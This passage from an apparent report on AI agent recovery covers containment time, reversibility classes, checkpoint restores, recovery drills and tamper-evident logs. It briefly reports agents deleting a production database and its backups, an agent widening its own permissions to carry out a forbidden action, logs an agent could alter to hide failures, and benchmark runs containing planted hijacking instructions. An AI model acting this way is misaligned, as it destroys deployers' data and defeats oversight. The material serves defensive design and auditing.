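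A percentile measured under light load can also underestimate containment time. Zhan and colleagues built a system called Airlock that sends stop commands to agents at three sites. In pilot runs, the 99th percentile for confirming a command was between 187 and 329 milliseconds, depending on the site, so they planned for 400. In the main runs, the 99th percentile at the busiest site reached 2,299 milliseconds. A deployer should therefore measure containment under the load it expects during a failure. It should also time the whole sequence from first harm to last confirmation, because adding the percentiles of the four parts does not generally give the percentile of the total.

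#### What the formula assumes

The formula treats the rate, the share of wrong actions and the loss per wrong action as constant. This assumption is most doubtful for the share. A deployer may know that 5% of its agent's refunds are wrong in normal operation, but a fault could make every refund wrong. In that case, the retailer with a 15-minute containment time can allow fewer than two refunds a minute, and the one with a 2-minute time about 12. It would be safer to set $w$ from failures the deployer has staged than from everyday accuracy.

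The rate has to cover every agent that draws on the same loss limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes an agent that is permitted to buy one item and delegates the purchase to two others. Each may buy one item, so together they can buy two without either breaking its own limit.

The formula also assumes that harm arrives as a stream of small losses. PocketOS lost its database to a single command in nine seconds, and no realistic containment time would have helped. The deployer has to be able to prevent or reverse an action like that.

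Finally, the formula assumes that wrong actions do not make each other worse. At Knight, the attempted repair spread the fault from one server to others, so the rate rose partway through. The loss also depended on the prices at which the firm could exit its unwanted positions, and its own trades had moved some of those prices by more than 10%.

#### When losses compound

Agents that read each other's output can spread an error in a similar way. Zhan and colleagues ran a smart-home service in which one agent supplies a schedule, an assistant answers users and sometimes switches a lamp, and a third agent operates other devices. They corrupted one entry in the schedule. The assistant read the entry and stored it in memory, so every later answer drew on it. The alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By then, the error had typically reached 15 of 81 tasks and caused 7 lamp commands.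 Without containment, another 13 commands followed.

If the harm spreads, the loss per minute grows while the deployer is still responding. Let the loss start at $a$ pounds a minute and grow at a constant proportional rate $g$. The total by time $T$ is then:

$$L = \int_0^T a\,e^{gt}\,dt = \frac{a}{g}\left(e^{gT} - 1\right)$$

At 33 refunds a minute, the retailer's agent loses about £67 a minute at first. If that rate of loss doubles every five minutes, the retailer will have lost about £3,400 after 15 minutes and about £30,000 after half an hour. The simple formula gives £1,000 and £2,000 for the same periods.

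With a containment time of 2 minutes, the simple formula is nearly right. An agent issuing 250 refunds a minute would lose about £1,150. To keep losses within £1,000 under this growth, the retailer could allow about 217 refunds a minute if containment takes 2 minutes, but only about 10 if it takes 15. Cutting containment time from 15 minutes to 2 therefore multiplies the permitted rate by about 22, compared with 7.5 under the simple formula.

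Real spread slows once an error has reached everything connected to it, so the exponential formula fits the early minutes best. A deployer is unlikely to know $g$ in advance, but if its agents share memory or pass work to each other, it can at least treat the simple formula's answer as too generous, especially when containment is slow.

### Stopping everything or only part

A deployer can often shorten containment by stopping more than it needs to. Nobody has to find the fault before disconnecting a whole system, but doing so also stops work that was going well. Some products let the deployer choose how much to stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account.

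In the smart-home experiment, when the alert came late, blocking the faulty schedule at its source prevented none of the 13 remaining lamp commands, because the assistant had already read the schedule. Blocking every device command prevented all 13 but also stopped the third agent, which had never used the schedule. Airlock, which records what each agent has read, blocked the 13 lamp commands and let all ten of the third agent's commands through.

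The choice arises again when the deployer wants to resume work. *SCOPE-DT* (Roy, 2026) simulated this choice for agents that act through digital twins, which are software models of a working system such as a factory or a payment network. In this design, each action depends on particular data and services. When one of these fails, the system withdraws authority only from actions that can no longer proceed without it. The system restores that authority after checking that the data are current again and that someone has dealt with any half-finished work.

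Roy compared this with suspending everything and with three other methods, in 288 simulated runs covering factory energy, bank payments and insurance claims. "Too early" means that a method restored authority before the system was ready, and the delay is the time it took after that point:

| Method | Unsafe actions carried out, as a share of all proposed | Unaffected safe work completed | Restored too early | Average delay |
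|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 28.98 s |
| Isolate a fixed local area | 10.84–12.39% | 94.83–95.13% | 10.64% | 7.22 s |
| Stop whatever the failure can reach | 2.72–3.25% | 100% | 9.78% | 9.05 s |
| Recheck every policy | 0.67–0.97% | 97.17–97.48% | 5.22% | 7.40 s |
| SCOPE-DT | 0.66–0.94% | 96.35–96.69% | 0.93% | 4.20 s |

Suspending everything never restored authority too early, but it took about 29 seconds longer than necessary and stopped all unaffected work in the meantime. SCOPE-DT took about 4 seconds longer than necessary and restored authority too early in 0.93% of cases.

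Which is better depends on how much damage a premature restoration would do by letting the harm start again. SCOPE-DT saves about 25 seconds of delay per incident in exchange for a 0.93% chance of resuming too soon. The two break even when a premature restoration is as damaging as about 44 minutes of suspended work ($24.78 / 0.0093 \approx 2{,}660$ seconds). An insurer that can correct a claim tomorrow might accept the risk, while a bank that cannot recall a payment might prefer to wait. This comparison leaves out the healthy work that a total suspension stops before the system is ready, and counting that work would favour selective containment.

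Roy's program generated the incidents, the correct answers and the recovery times, so the exact figures should carry little weight. It used a separate recovery model for each method, and the 29 and 4 seconds partly reflect how he set up those models. He also counted a premature restoration as a delay of zero, which barely changes SCOPE-DT's average but makes the methods that resumed too early more often look faster. The direction of the trade-off is more believable than its size, because a selective method has to judge correctly which actions depend on the failed part, and missing records can lead it to release the wrong ones.

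A deployer can also combine the two approaches. In its more selective mode, Airlock first places a broad hold around the fault, waits until every site has confirmed the hold, and then releases the holds it does not need. In the main tests, no faulty action got through after that confirmation. The method relies on an alert that correctly identifies where the fault began, and on every agent's actions passing through a gateway that can block them.

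## Reversal coverage

Containing an agent stops the damage from growing, but the deployer still has to repair the harm already done. Reversal coverage is the share of the possible harm that the deployer has shown it can undo, and it depends heavily on what counts as undoing.

### Restoring and compensating

Restoration puts things back as they were before the agent acted. Compensation leaves the change, or a trace of it, and offsets the harm with another action, but some harm can be neither undone nor offset.

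Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agents' actions by how fully they can be undone. If an agent creates a file, it can delete it. If it sends a mistaken email, it can only send a correction, and if it books the wrong ticket, it can cancel for a fee. Their examples of irreversible actions are settling a financial transaction and deleting unique data with no backup. They put actions such as reading a file in a separate class because these change nothing.

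A deployer can plan compensation in advance. The saga pattern, which database researchers described in 1987, splits a long process into steps and pairs each step with one that offsets it. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't find a car, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight. *POLAR* (2026) describes several systems that apply this approach to agents. One of them, SagaLLM, writes the compensating steps while it builds the workflow.

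A deployer has to know what an agent's outside effects were to compensate for them. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends linking every payment or message to the records that justified it, so that a deployer who later finds a bad record can trace what followed from it. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey expose any rollback mechanism. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that 40 clearly showed how the agent's use of tools was controlled, but only two clearly showed how to recover from a mistake. Some of these systems may have recovery mechanisms that the public documents don't describe.

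*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, determined by how the tool works and how difficult rollback is in practice. But that difficulty varies with the deployer's preparation, so anyone applying a recovery condition has to assess each action in the environment where the agent will perform it.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, offer a scale for making that assessment. They published it in November 2026 with a program that classifies an agent's proposed actions before they run:

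| Class | What recovery requires | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside has changed | Reading a database | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded earlier state | Saving a change in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that reaches an acceptable equivalent | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
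| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would be enough | Sending content to outsiders | Never act alone |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three requirements. The deployer must have a full record of the earlier state, from a version history or a copy made beforehand. Whoever would undo the action must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's involvement. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

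Suppose an agent puts the wrong prices on a shop's website. The shop has saved the old prices and its staff can put them back, which satisfies the first two requirements. If a customer has already bought something at the wrong price, the third is not met, and the shop has to honour the sale or compensate the customer. An audit log of the change might satisfy the first requirement but not the others.

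The classifier assigns R4 to any action it does not recognise. If an action has several effects, the hardest one to undo determines the class. A deployer can lower an action to R1 by arranging to save the earlier state first, but the classifier applies the lower class only after confirmation that the copy exists. Deployers cannot lower the class of a disclosure, because restoring a backup does not make people forget what they have read.

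#### How far the ratings can be trusted

Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. These ratings are drafts made with the help of AI, and they do not measure how often agents take irreversible actions.

Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, declined to rate two for lack of evidence, and matched the registry on 75 of the other 148. Sufi's rating was higher than the registry's for 67 tools and lower for six. The sample included all 31 tools in R1, and Sufi kept only one of them there, moving 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. The review was not independent, because Sufi is a co-author and approved most of the ratings in batches from an AI's suggestions. Many of the disagreements came from different assumptions about whether an outsider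 might see the change and who would carry out the recovery. Two careful deployers could therefore calculate very different coverage for the same agent unless a rule settled those assumptions.

The researchers also tested how the classes would affect approvals, using 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two public benchmarks. Of these, 949 contained planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. They replayed the records and counted how often each policy would have required approval. Their policy combined the classes with a guard. Once the agent has read something, the guard treats any call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

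The replay included 29 runs in which a successful attack could be tied to a particular action. The proposed policy would have paused all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler policy that asked before every write. On the 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler policy. It would have paused the 11 extra attacks only because it counted a visit to a web page as a possible leak, and without that assumption it too would have paused 18. The replay gives some reason to watch for leaks through tools that seem only to read, but little reason to expect fewer approval requests. Nobody re-ran the agents, so the replay cannot show what would have happened after a pause.

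### When undoing erases someone else's work

The experiments that bear most directly on coverage had an agent's change undone after somebody else had carried on working. In the first, the researchers edited a text file, in some cases added a colleague's later edit, and tried three ways of removing the agent's change. Each result was the same for all four versions of the file:

| Later edit by a colleague | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Merge the versions |
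|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | Colleague's edit lost | Undo postponed, edit kept | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| On the same line | Colleague's edit lost | Undo postponed, edit kept | Undo postponed, edit kept |

They found similar problems in Git and in the database SQLite. In Git, the documented way to undo a commit (a saved change) is to step back by one commit. When a colleague had committed after the agent, this removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file survived on disk. In SQLite, an agent created a table and a colleague then added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's change also destroyed the colleague's row. A recovery test that only compared the database before and after would still have passed, because the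 database had returned to exactly its original state.

Simple guards prevented these losses. One checked whether anything had changed since the agent acted and, if so, postponed the undo. Another saved the old value of a database entry and restored it only if the entry still held the value the agent had written. This worked even when a colleague had changed a different row in the meantime.

Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases by hand, used small artificial files and databases, and never had two people write at the same time. Their experiments show that these losses can happen but don't measure how often. Still, a deployer that tests its undo on an idle copy of a system will probably overstate its coverage. Coverage is also likely to fall the longer a failure goes unnoticed, because more work builds on it.

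### Coverage by count and by harm

For each type of action $i$, let $n_i$ be the number of actions the agent could take in some period, $h_i$ the harm that one of them would do if it were wrong, and $u_i$ the share of that harm that the deployer has shown it can undo. $u_i$ is 1 for full restoration, 0 where nothing helps, and somewhere between for partial compensation. There are two ways to calculate coverage:

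$$V_{\text{count}} = \frac{\sum_i n_i u_i}{\sum_i n_i} \qquad\qquad V_{\text{harm}} = \frac{\sum_i n_i h_i u_i}{\sum_i n_i h_i}$$

Suppose an agent makes 980 edits that the deployer can fully reverse, each worth £10 if wrong, and 20 irreversible payments of £5,000. By count, coverage is $980 / 1{,}000 = 98\%$. The edits put £9,800 at risk and the payments £100,000, so by harm it is:

$$V_{\text{harm}} = \frac{9{,}800}{9{,}800 + 100{,}000} \approx 9\%$$

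Published figures so far are counts of actions, not weighted by harm. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified only 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls as apparently irreversible. Nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering. If each irreversible call could do a thousand times as much harm as a reversible one, deployers who could undo every reversible call would still cover only about 11% of the potential harm. Anthropic warns that averages can obscure the riskiest deployments.

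Zhai and colleagues define a "reversibility ratio" as the share of the tools available for a task that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. On Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings, their whole registry would score about 68%, although only 31 of the 203 tools that change something (15%) are in R1. The ratio can therefore be high simply because an agent has many read-only tools. Weighting by harm removes most of this effect, since a read that discloses nothing does no harm and adds nothing to either sum.

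A recovery condition needs coverage measured by harm, because its purpose is to limit the loss that a deployer cannot repair. It also needs that loss in pounds, because high coverage of a large deployment can still leave a large loss. In the example, £100,000 is beyond repair, while a much larger deployment with 99% coverage of £50 million would leave £500,000. If a person approved each of the 20 payments, those payments would no longer be part of the agent's permitted autonomy, and coverage of the rest would be 100%.

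#### Why the weights are open to dispute

The result is sensitive to $h_i$. Coverage in the example would be about 49% if a wrong payment did £500 of harm, and about 1% if it did £50,000. A payment has a known amount, but the harm from a leaked medical record or a misleading message to a customer is much harder to state in pounds.

For a recovery condition, possible harm is a better basis for the weights than expected harm, which also reflects how likely each mistake is. The rule already has a separate limit for the agent's competence, so weighting by expected harm would give an agent credit twice for rarely making mistakes. If 5% of edits and 0.1% of payments go wrong, for example, the expected harm is £490 from edits and £100 from payments, and coverage rises to 83%.

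Compensation is also difficult to account for. If the deployer could show that its bank recovers half the money from mistaken payments, $u_i$ for payments would be 0.5 and coverage would rise from 9% to about 54%. Whether that increase is fair depends on who bears the rest of the loss. Dataiku, which sells software for managing AI, distinguishes technical reversal from a correction that the affected person would recognise. A lender can reverse a mistaken refusal in its records within seconds, but by then the applicant may have lost the house. A lender that counted only its own costs would give this harm almost no weight.

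No formula can settle these choices, but a deployer can at least publish its weights, state whose losses they include, and show how much coverage changes when the weights change. In the payments example, coverage ranges from poor to very poor, which may be enough to make a decision.

### Backups beyond the agent's credentials

A backup counts towards coverage only if it would survive the failure it is meant to repair. PocketOS lost its database and its backups to the same command, so those backups would not have counted. Under Jarmak's strict test, no credential available to the agent should allow it to delete, rewrite or replace a backup, or shorten the time for which the deployer keeps it. If the agent needs to know when the last backup ran or whether the last trial restore worked, it can use a read-only monitor.

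A backup stored in a different place is still at risk if the agent can reach it indirectly. The agent might be able to take on a backup administrator's role, edit the policy that sets its own permissions, find an administrator's token, or ask a service with wider rights to delete the backup. Jarmak therefore recommends tracing every such path from the agent's credentials to the resources it could affect, rather than relying on the list of tools in its prompt.

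The deployer can then test the separation. It attempts the forbidden deletion under the agent's ordinary identity and confirms that the backup system itself blocks it. It also uses the wider permissions granted for a specific job to check that the intended action works and that related destructive actions still fail. A pass applies only to the configuration tested, so the tests need repeating after any change to a role, tool or delegated permission. Jarmak supports separation with incident reports from individual organisations, not a controlled comparison, but a deployer can easily check whether the boundary holds in its own system.

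A recovery condition requires that somebody already has authority to write the old state back. That authority should belong to the deployer's staff or to a recovery system that the agent does not control. If the agent held it, the deployer might be tempted to give the agent control of the backups, which would end their separation.

Even good backups cover only what the deployer holds. *Parallax* (2026) proposes a design that saves enough state before each destructive action to roll it back, so that nothing within the system's control is irreversible. This guarantee does not extend to emails, published messages or calls to other companies' services, and the paper recommends that a person approve irreversible actions of that kind.

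### Restoring the agent leaves its effects in place

Many products can return an agent to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 such systems. Some save the agent's conversation and progress, some save the files it is working on, and some save a whole virtual machine, including its running programs. None of them reverses the agent's changes to the outside world, so a payment made after the checkpoint still stands, and the restored agent may have no record of it.

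An agent restored from a checkpoint may repeat a payment it has already made. Banks and other services often guard against duplicates by giving each request a unique reference and ignoring a second request with the same one. Ordinary software repeats its request exactly, but an agent writes a new one, often with a new reference. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank. The agent repeated the transfer in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. A restored agent may also try to reuse a single-use approval, because it still holds the approval but has no record of using it. In the tests, a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every attempt at reuse.

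Changing when the software saves its progress does not solve the problem. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed outside resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the record of it. When the action came first, the restored agent usually repeated it, and recovery failed in 90 cases. When the record came first, the agent usually skipped the action even though it had never happened, and recovery failed in 93. The researchers timed the interruptions for the worst moment, so these are not everyday failure rates. A remedy has to involve either the outside service, which could for example recognise a repeated action, or a lasting record of effects that a restore does not erase.

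A deployer cannot safely rely on an agent framework's documentation. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested how five frameworks resume interrupted work, and no two behaved alike. CrewAI's documentation states that a restored run does not repeat completed work, but in the tests, restored runs repeated completed steps that had outside effects. LangGraph did not repeat completed work after a planned pause but repeated some after a crash. A company that switches frameworks could therefore lose a protection without warning.

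Returning the agent to a checkpoint proves only that the deployer can restore what the checkpoint contains. Every payment, message or other outside effect needs its own entry, with a way to reverse or compensate for it.

### Whether a restored agent may continue

Someone also has to decide whether the agent should resume work. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, September 2026) treats this decision as separate from the restore, because a saved state is not necessarily a suitable one.

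Suppose an agent is editing a document, and checkpoint A holds a version that passed its checks. The agent saves a later edit as checkpoint B, the edit fails a check, and then a tool call fails. It would be better to restore A and retry, provided A's approval is still valid and a retry is safe. Starting again would discard the approved work in A, and restoring B would bring back the rejected edit.

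If the failed tool call may already have changed something outside, a retry could do it twice. A is still a good version of the document, but there may be no safe action to take from it. Zhang and Liu therefore judge the checkpoint and the next action together. If $b$ is a checkpoint and $r$ is an action such as retrying or making a new plan, the permitted combinations are:

$$\{(b, r) : \text{current evidence supports } b, \text{ and the policy allows } r \text{ from } b\}$$

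The system may continue only with a pair from this set. If the set is empty, it must withhold permission and either stop or call a person. Depending on the policy, it may also withhold permission when a pair exists. After a restore, the system checks that it has recovered the chosen state exactly. It records the decision, the reason and what the agent then did, and stores this record outside the restored state so that a rollback cannot erase it.

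In one experiment, a language model produced 20 pairs of documents, each with an approved version and a later version that had failed its check. In all 20 cases, a system that always restored the newest checkpoint chose the failed version, while Zhang and Liu's rule chose the approved one. The model then repaired the document, and all 40 final files passed. Inspecting only those files would not have revealed that half of the runs had started from a version the policy excluded.

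Another experiment ran 18 cases twice each. In six cases the agent was allowed to continue, in six the evidence for every checkpoint had expired, and in six an unresolved outside effect ruled out every action. The system made the required decision in all 36 runs. Zhang and Liu wrote the policies and built the cases themselves, so the perfect score shows that the software followed its rules, but not that the rules would suit a real company. They also tested the document system and the permission system separately.

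A further test replaced the program that requests actions with one that widened its own permissions, and the forbidden action went ahead. The checker accepted the run as compliant when it took its copy of the policy from the replacement program. When it used a copy made before the replacement started, it detected the violation, but only after the action had taken effect, and it did not reverse the action.

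## How a deployer can demonstrate recovery, and who can check

Containment time and reversal coverage count towards a recovery condition only once a deployer has demonstrated them. The deployer can offer five kinds of evidence, which differ in how much of the recovery its staff have carried out.

### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan | The deployer has thought about failures and assigned duties | Whether any step works |
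| Discussion exercise | Staff know who decides and whom to call | How long each step takes, and whether the technical controls work |
| Timed drill in a test system | The controls and restores work there, and how fast | Whether the live system would behave the same way |
| Drill in live operation | Staff notice, contain and repair a small failure in normal conditions | Whether they could handle a large or unfamiliar one |
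| Record of real incidents | The deployer recovered from an actual failure | Whether it would recover from a different one, or with its present set-up |

theCUBE Research's *The New Measure of Cyber Recovery* calls a recovery plan an assumption until the organisation has exercised it. Plans also go out of date. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* warns of contact lists that name people who have moved on and instructions that refer to retired systems. Some companies even store their emergency instructions in a system that depends on the agent infrastructure, so staff lose the instructions when they need them.

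In a discussion exercise, staff talk through a failure without touching any system. A retailer might ask its team who is allowed to switch off refunds on a Sunday night, and discover that nobody on duty has the authority. The exercise costs little and prepares staff for the decision to stop an agent, but it doesn't measure how long recovery takes.

A deployer can demonstrate recovery with a timed drill. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends setting a target recovery time for each kind of failure and injecting failures every quarter in a non-production environment. The failures should hit several components at once, because mechanisms that work separately can fail in combination. The guidance is mostly about keeping a service running when an agent breaks down, so a company could follow much of it without practising how to reverse an agent's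 wrong payments.

A test system may also lack the live system's traffic, credentials and outside suppliers. To include them, the retailer could run the test on the live system, using a script with the agent's credentials to send wrong refunds to a few customer accounts it had opened for itself. It would measure the time from the first refund until staff had contained the failure, and no customer would lose money. According to an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, several heads of security tested a kill switch and found that some of their AI services could not stop immediately. They had to isolate those services in a series of steps before they could be confident the services had stopped.

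A company has to rehearse large losses on a full-size copy of its main database and keep live drills small, because deleting the real database to test recovery could destroy the data permanently.

Real incidents are not staged, but the deployer cannot choose which failures they test. PocketOS has now been through a real recovery, which mostly showed that Railway had a copy of the data. A record with no incidents is even weaker evidence that a deployer can recover, since the agent may simply not have failed yet.

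Each kind of evidence can also cover only the systems and not the work they support. theCUBE Research points out that restoring backups or bringing applications online does not establish that a business can operate. It proposes exercises that start from an operational problem, such as an agent making unauthorised changes across several systems. The exercises then examine whether employees can work, whether customers can get the service, and who decides that the systems are safe to reconnect.

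### What a run of clean drills proves

Suppose a deployer sets its pass mark in advance, for example containment within 15 minutes and full restoration within an hour. If each drill has the same probability $p$ of failing, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ clean drills in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

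$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Clean drills, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at one drill a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3 months |
| 4 | 53% | 1 year |
| 20 | 14% | 5 years |
| 59 | Just under 5% | Almost 15 years |
| 299 | Just under 1% | Almost 75 years |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but 20 clean drills do not rule out a rate of almost one in seven. If one drill fails, the deployer needs 93 drills in total, rather than 59, to get the bound below 5%.

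A deployer also has to estimate the 95th percentile of containment time from its drills before it can base a loss limit on it. With 59 independent drills, the chance that all of them were faster than the true 95th percentile is $0.95^{59}$, or about 4.8%, so the slowest drill time is a reasonably safe figure to use. With 20 drills the chance is 36%, so the slowest time could easily be too short.

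Few deployers could run 59 full drills, but some parts of a recovery need no people. Software can revoke a token or restore a backup every night, which would produce 59 results in two months. Staff have to notice a strange event and decide to stop the agent, and they can't rehearse that as often. A deployer could therefore report the automated and human steps separately, with a large sample for the first and a small one for the second.

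### Why real drills prove less than the formula

The formula assumes that drills are independent, but people learn from one drill to the next. SimSpace, which sells simulated environments for cyber exercises, reports that teams running frequent, realistic simulations improve their readiness scores by 20–50% per event and reach a high level within four to six events. This is a good reason to hold drills, but it also means that a team's tenth result is a poor guide to how its newest members would perform, or how anyone would handle a failure they had not practised.

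Results depend on the scenario too. SimSpace's *The State of Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that one organisation's performance could vary by about 10–25 percentage points between events, depending on scenario complexity, tool configuration and the team's familiarity. Suppose a deployer runs six scenarios ten times each and passes all 60 drills. If the outcome depends entirely on the scenario, the deployer has effectively run only six trials, and the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 39% rather than just under 5%. Nightly restores have the same weakness, because one wrong setting can affect all of them.

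Drills are also less realistic than failures. Staff may know that one is coming, and whoever designs it can stage only failures they have thought of. Suppose one real failure in ten is of a kind that the deployer has never drilled. Even after 59 clean drills, the evidence would allow a failure rate of about 5% on the familiar kinds and up to 100% on the unfamiliar one:

$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 1 = 14.5\%$$

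Further drills on the same scenarios could never bring this figure below 10%. Adding a new kind of failure to the programme would strengthen the deployer's case more than repeating an old one.

Some evidence links frequent drills to better recovery. Dell's *Cyber Resilience Confidence vs. Capability Gap* describes a survey in which 61% of organisations that ran simulations at least monthly recovered successfully from incidents, compared with 38% of those that ran them less often. Dell sells backup systems, and the companies that drill most may also have better staff and larger budgets, so the gap does not measure the effect of drilling.

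A failed drill is strong evidence that something needs fixing, but a clean record only modestly supports the claim that a deployer will recover. A recovery condition could therefore more usefully require deployers to run drills on the most damaging scenarios, and to repeat any they fail, than demand statistical proof of a low failure rate, which would exclude almost all of them.

### When old results stop counting

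Drill results and tests of backup separation apply only to the set-up tested. A new model may make different mistakes or make them faster. A new tool may let the agent take actions that nobody has practised undoing, and wider permissions may give it access to the backups.

*Response to Consultation*, by Erik P, proposes one way to track such changes. It is an individual's submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally. Under the proposal, an agent's authorization covers only its approved configuration, which is identified by a fingerprint, a short code computed from the model, the surrounding software, the list of tools and the deployment settings. If any of these changes, the fingerprint no longer matches and the authorization lapses. A deployer could attach the same fingerprint to each drill result, so an auditor could see which results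 apply to the current agent.

Applying this strictly would leave very little evidence. A company that drills monthly and changes its model twice a year would never have more than six current results, and six clean drills only put an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate. A more sensible rule would retest only the parts of the recovery that a change affects. Replacing the model does not alter the time needed to copy a database back from a separate account, so that result can stand if the data and the backup system are the same, but detection and containment need a new drill. The fingerprint also doesn't record changes outside the agent, such as a new hosting company or the departure of the only engineer who knew how to run the restore.

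### How many companies have tried

Few companies seem to have run even one such drill. Krista Case of theCUBE Research interviewed 25 security and resilience practitioners about their companies' AI agents. In SiliconANGLE's *AI cyber resilience and the trust gap* (2026), she and Dave Vellante report that only four of the 25 organisations had rehearsed an AI or agent incident, even partially. They conclude that companies' confidence in recovery often exceeds what they have tested.

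Faye (2026), in *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan*, reports from the same study that 11 of the 25 companies acknowledged gaps in their ability to reconstruct what agents had done across different systems. Faye also reports that none of the 19 with agents in production let an agent carry out high-risk actions without a person involved. These companies are limiting permitted autonomy through approvals, which is reasonable for a company that has not tested its recovery. A recovery condition would give them a way to relax some of those approvals.

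The sample is too small for precise figures. Even if theCUBE Research had picked the 25 at random, four out of 25 could mean anything from about 5% to 36% of all such companies. Its commercial position also matters, because it did the interviews for its own summit on AI and resilience, and SiliconANGLE (2026) announced that Dell would lead the main programme. Companies that sell recovery products, such as Dell, gain from a finding that customers are unprepared.

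*AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports similar results from a larger survey by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff. In that survey, 71% of organisations had run no AI incident response exercise, and 3% had mature, formal instructions for AI incidents. These exercises cover data leaks, AI-assisted fraud and misuse by employees, so the share of organisations that have rehearsed an agent's own mistake is probably smaller than the remaining 29%.

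### What an auditor would need

The difficulty those eleven practitioners described would also stop an auditor. SiliconANGLE's study examined whether an organisation could establish what an agent did, work out how that affected other systems, and recover the affected business processes. The last two tasks depend on the first, which requires logs.

#### Logs that the agent cannot alter

An agent that can edit its own log can erase evidence of a failure, by mistake or on purpose. The log therefore needs to be kept separate from the agent, just as a backup does. The agent's actions should add records, but no credential it can access should allow it to change or delete them.

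Erik P's proposal goes further by placing a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. The checkpoint verifies each request and then writes a signed receipt, including for requests it refuses. The receipt records the time, the agent, the tool, the type of action, the authorization behind it and the rules applied. It also contains hashes of the action's details and of the inputs that influenced it. A hash is a short code computed from some data, and any change to the data produces a different code. Each receipt includes the hash of the one before, so if $r_k$ is the content of receipt $k$ and $H$ is the hash function, the chain is:

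$$h_k = H(r_k, h_{k-1})$$

If someone alters receipt 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in receipt 41. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite every later receipt and sign each one again. Anyone with the signing key could do that, so the deployer should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as the auditor, who can compare it with the chain later.

Erik P argues that ordinary logs record what happened but not who authorised it, whether the configuration matched the approved one, or whether the action was within the agent's scope. An auditor would need all of this to tell a recovery failure from a permission failure. Erik P is a practitioner with patent applications in related areas, and he offers no test results for his proposed design.

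#### A chain of actions that someone can reconstruct

Receipts show that records are intact, but they do not contain the information needed to repair a failure. For example, an auditor can use the hash of a payment to confirm that the payment record is genuine, but nobody can work out the amount or recipient from the hash. The deployer also has to keep the underlying details and, for anything it plans to restore, the earlier state.

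The chain can also be incomplete. An action that bypasses the checkpoint leaves no receipt, and the PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had meant it to have. To look for gaps, an auditor can trace a sample of receipts to their effects in other systems. The auditor can then take records that the agent does not control, such as a bank statement or a hosting company's activity log, and look for the matching receipts. A payment on the statement with no receipt means that the agent, or somebody using its credentials, can act without being logged.

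#### Restore tests that the auditor selects

A deployer that chooses its own restore tests can choose the ones it expects to pass. Suppose it has 20 sets of data and can restore 18 of them. If it picks three for the auditor to watch, it can pass every time. If the auditor picks three at random, the chance of including at least one of the two bad sets is:

$$1 - \frac{17 \times 16}{20 \times 19} \approx 28\%$$

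With ten sets, the chance rises to 76%, so random choice helps only if the sample is fairly large. An auditor with time for only a few tests would do better to start with the data whose loss would do the most harm, and add some at random so that the deployer cannot neglect the rest. The auditor should also choose the date of the backup and, where possible, the day of the drill, which makes it harder for the deployer to rehearse the case it will have to show.

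### Three ways to check

The cheapest check is self-attestation, in which the deployer states that it meets the requirement and may publish its results. However, a company may not know whether it does. In SimSpace's survey, 77% of security leaders rated their confidence in their AI-based security operations four or five out of five, yet 20% of respondents could not consistently measure how well they detected or responded to attacks. A false statement can have consequences if it appears in a contract or an insurance application.

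Internal auditors work for the deployer but outside the team that runs the agent, and usually report to the board. They know the systems, can see confidential records and can arrange a drill at short notice. Their checks may be enough for a large company's own policy. Customers and regulators have less reason to rely on auditors whose employer benefits from a good result.

An outside examination addresses that problem but costs more. The closest established model in the US is SOC 2, a report by an independent accountant on a service company's controls. In comments published by California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, accountants describe it as covering controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

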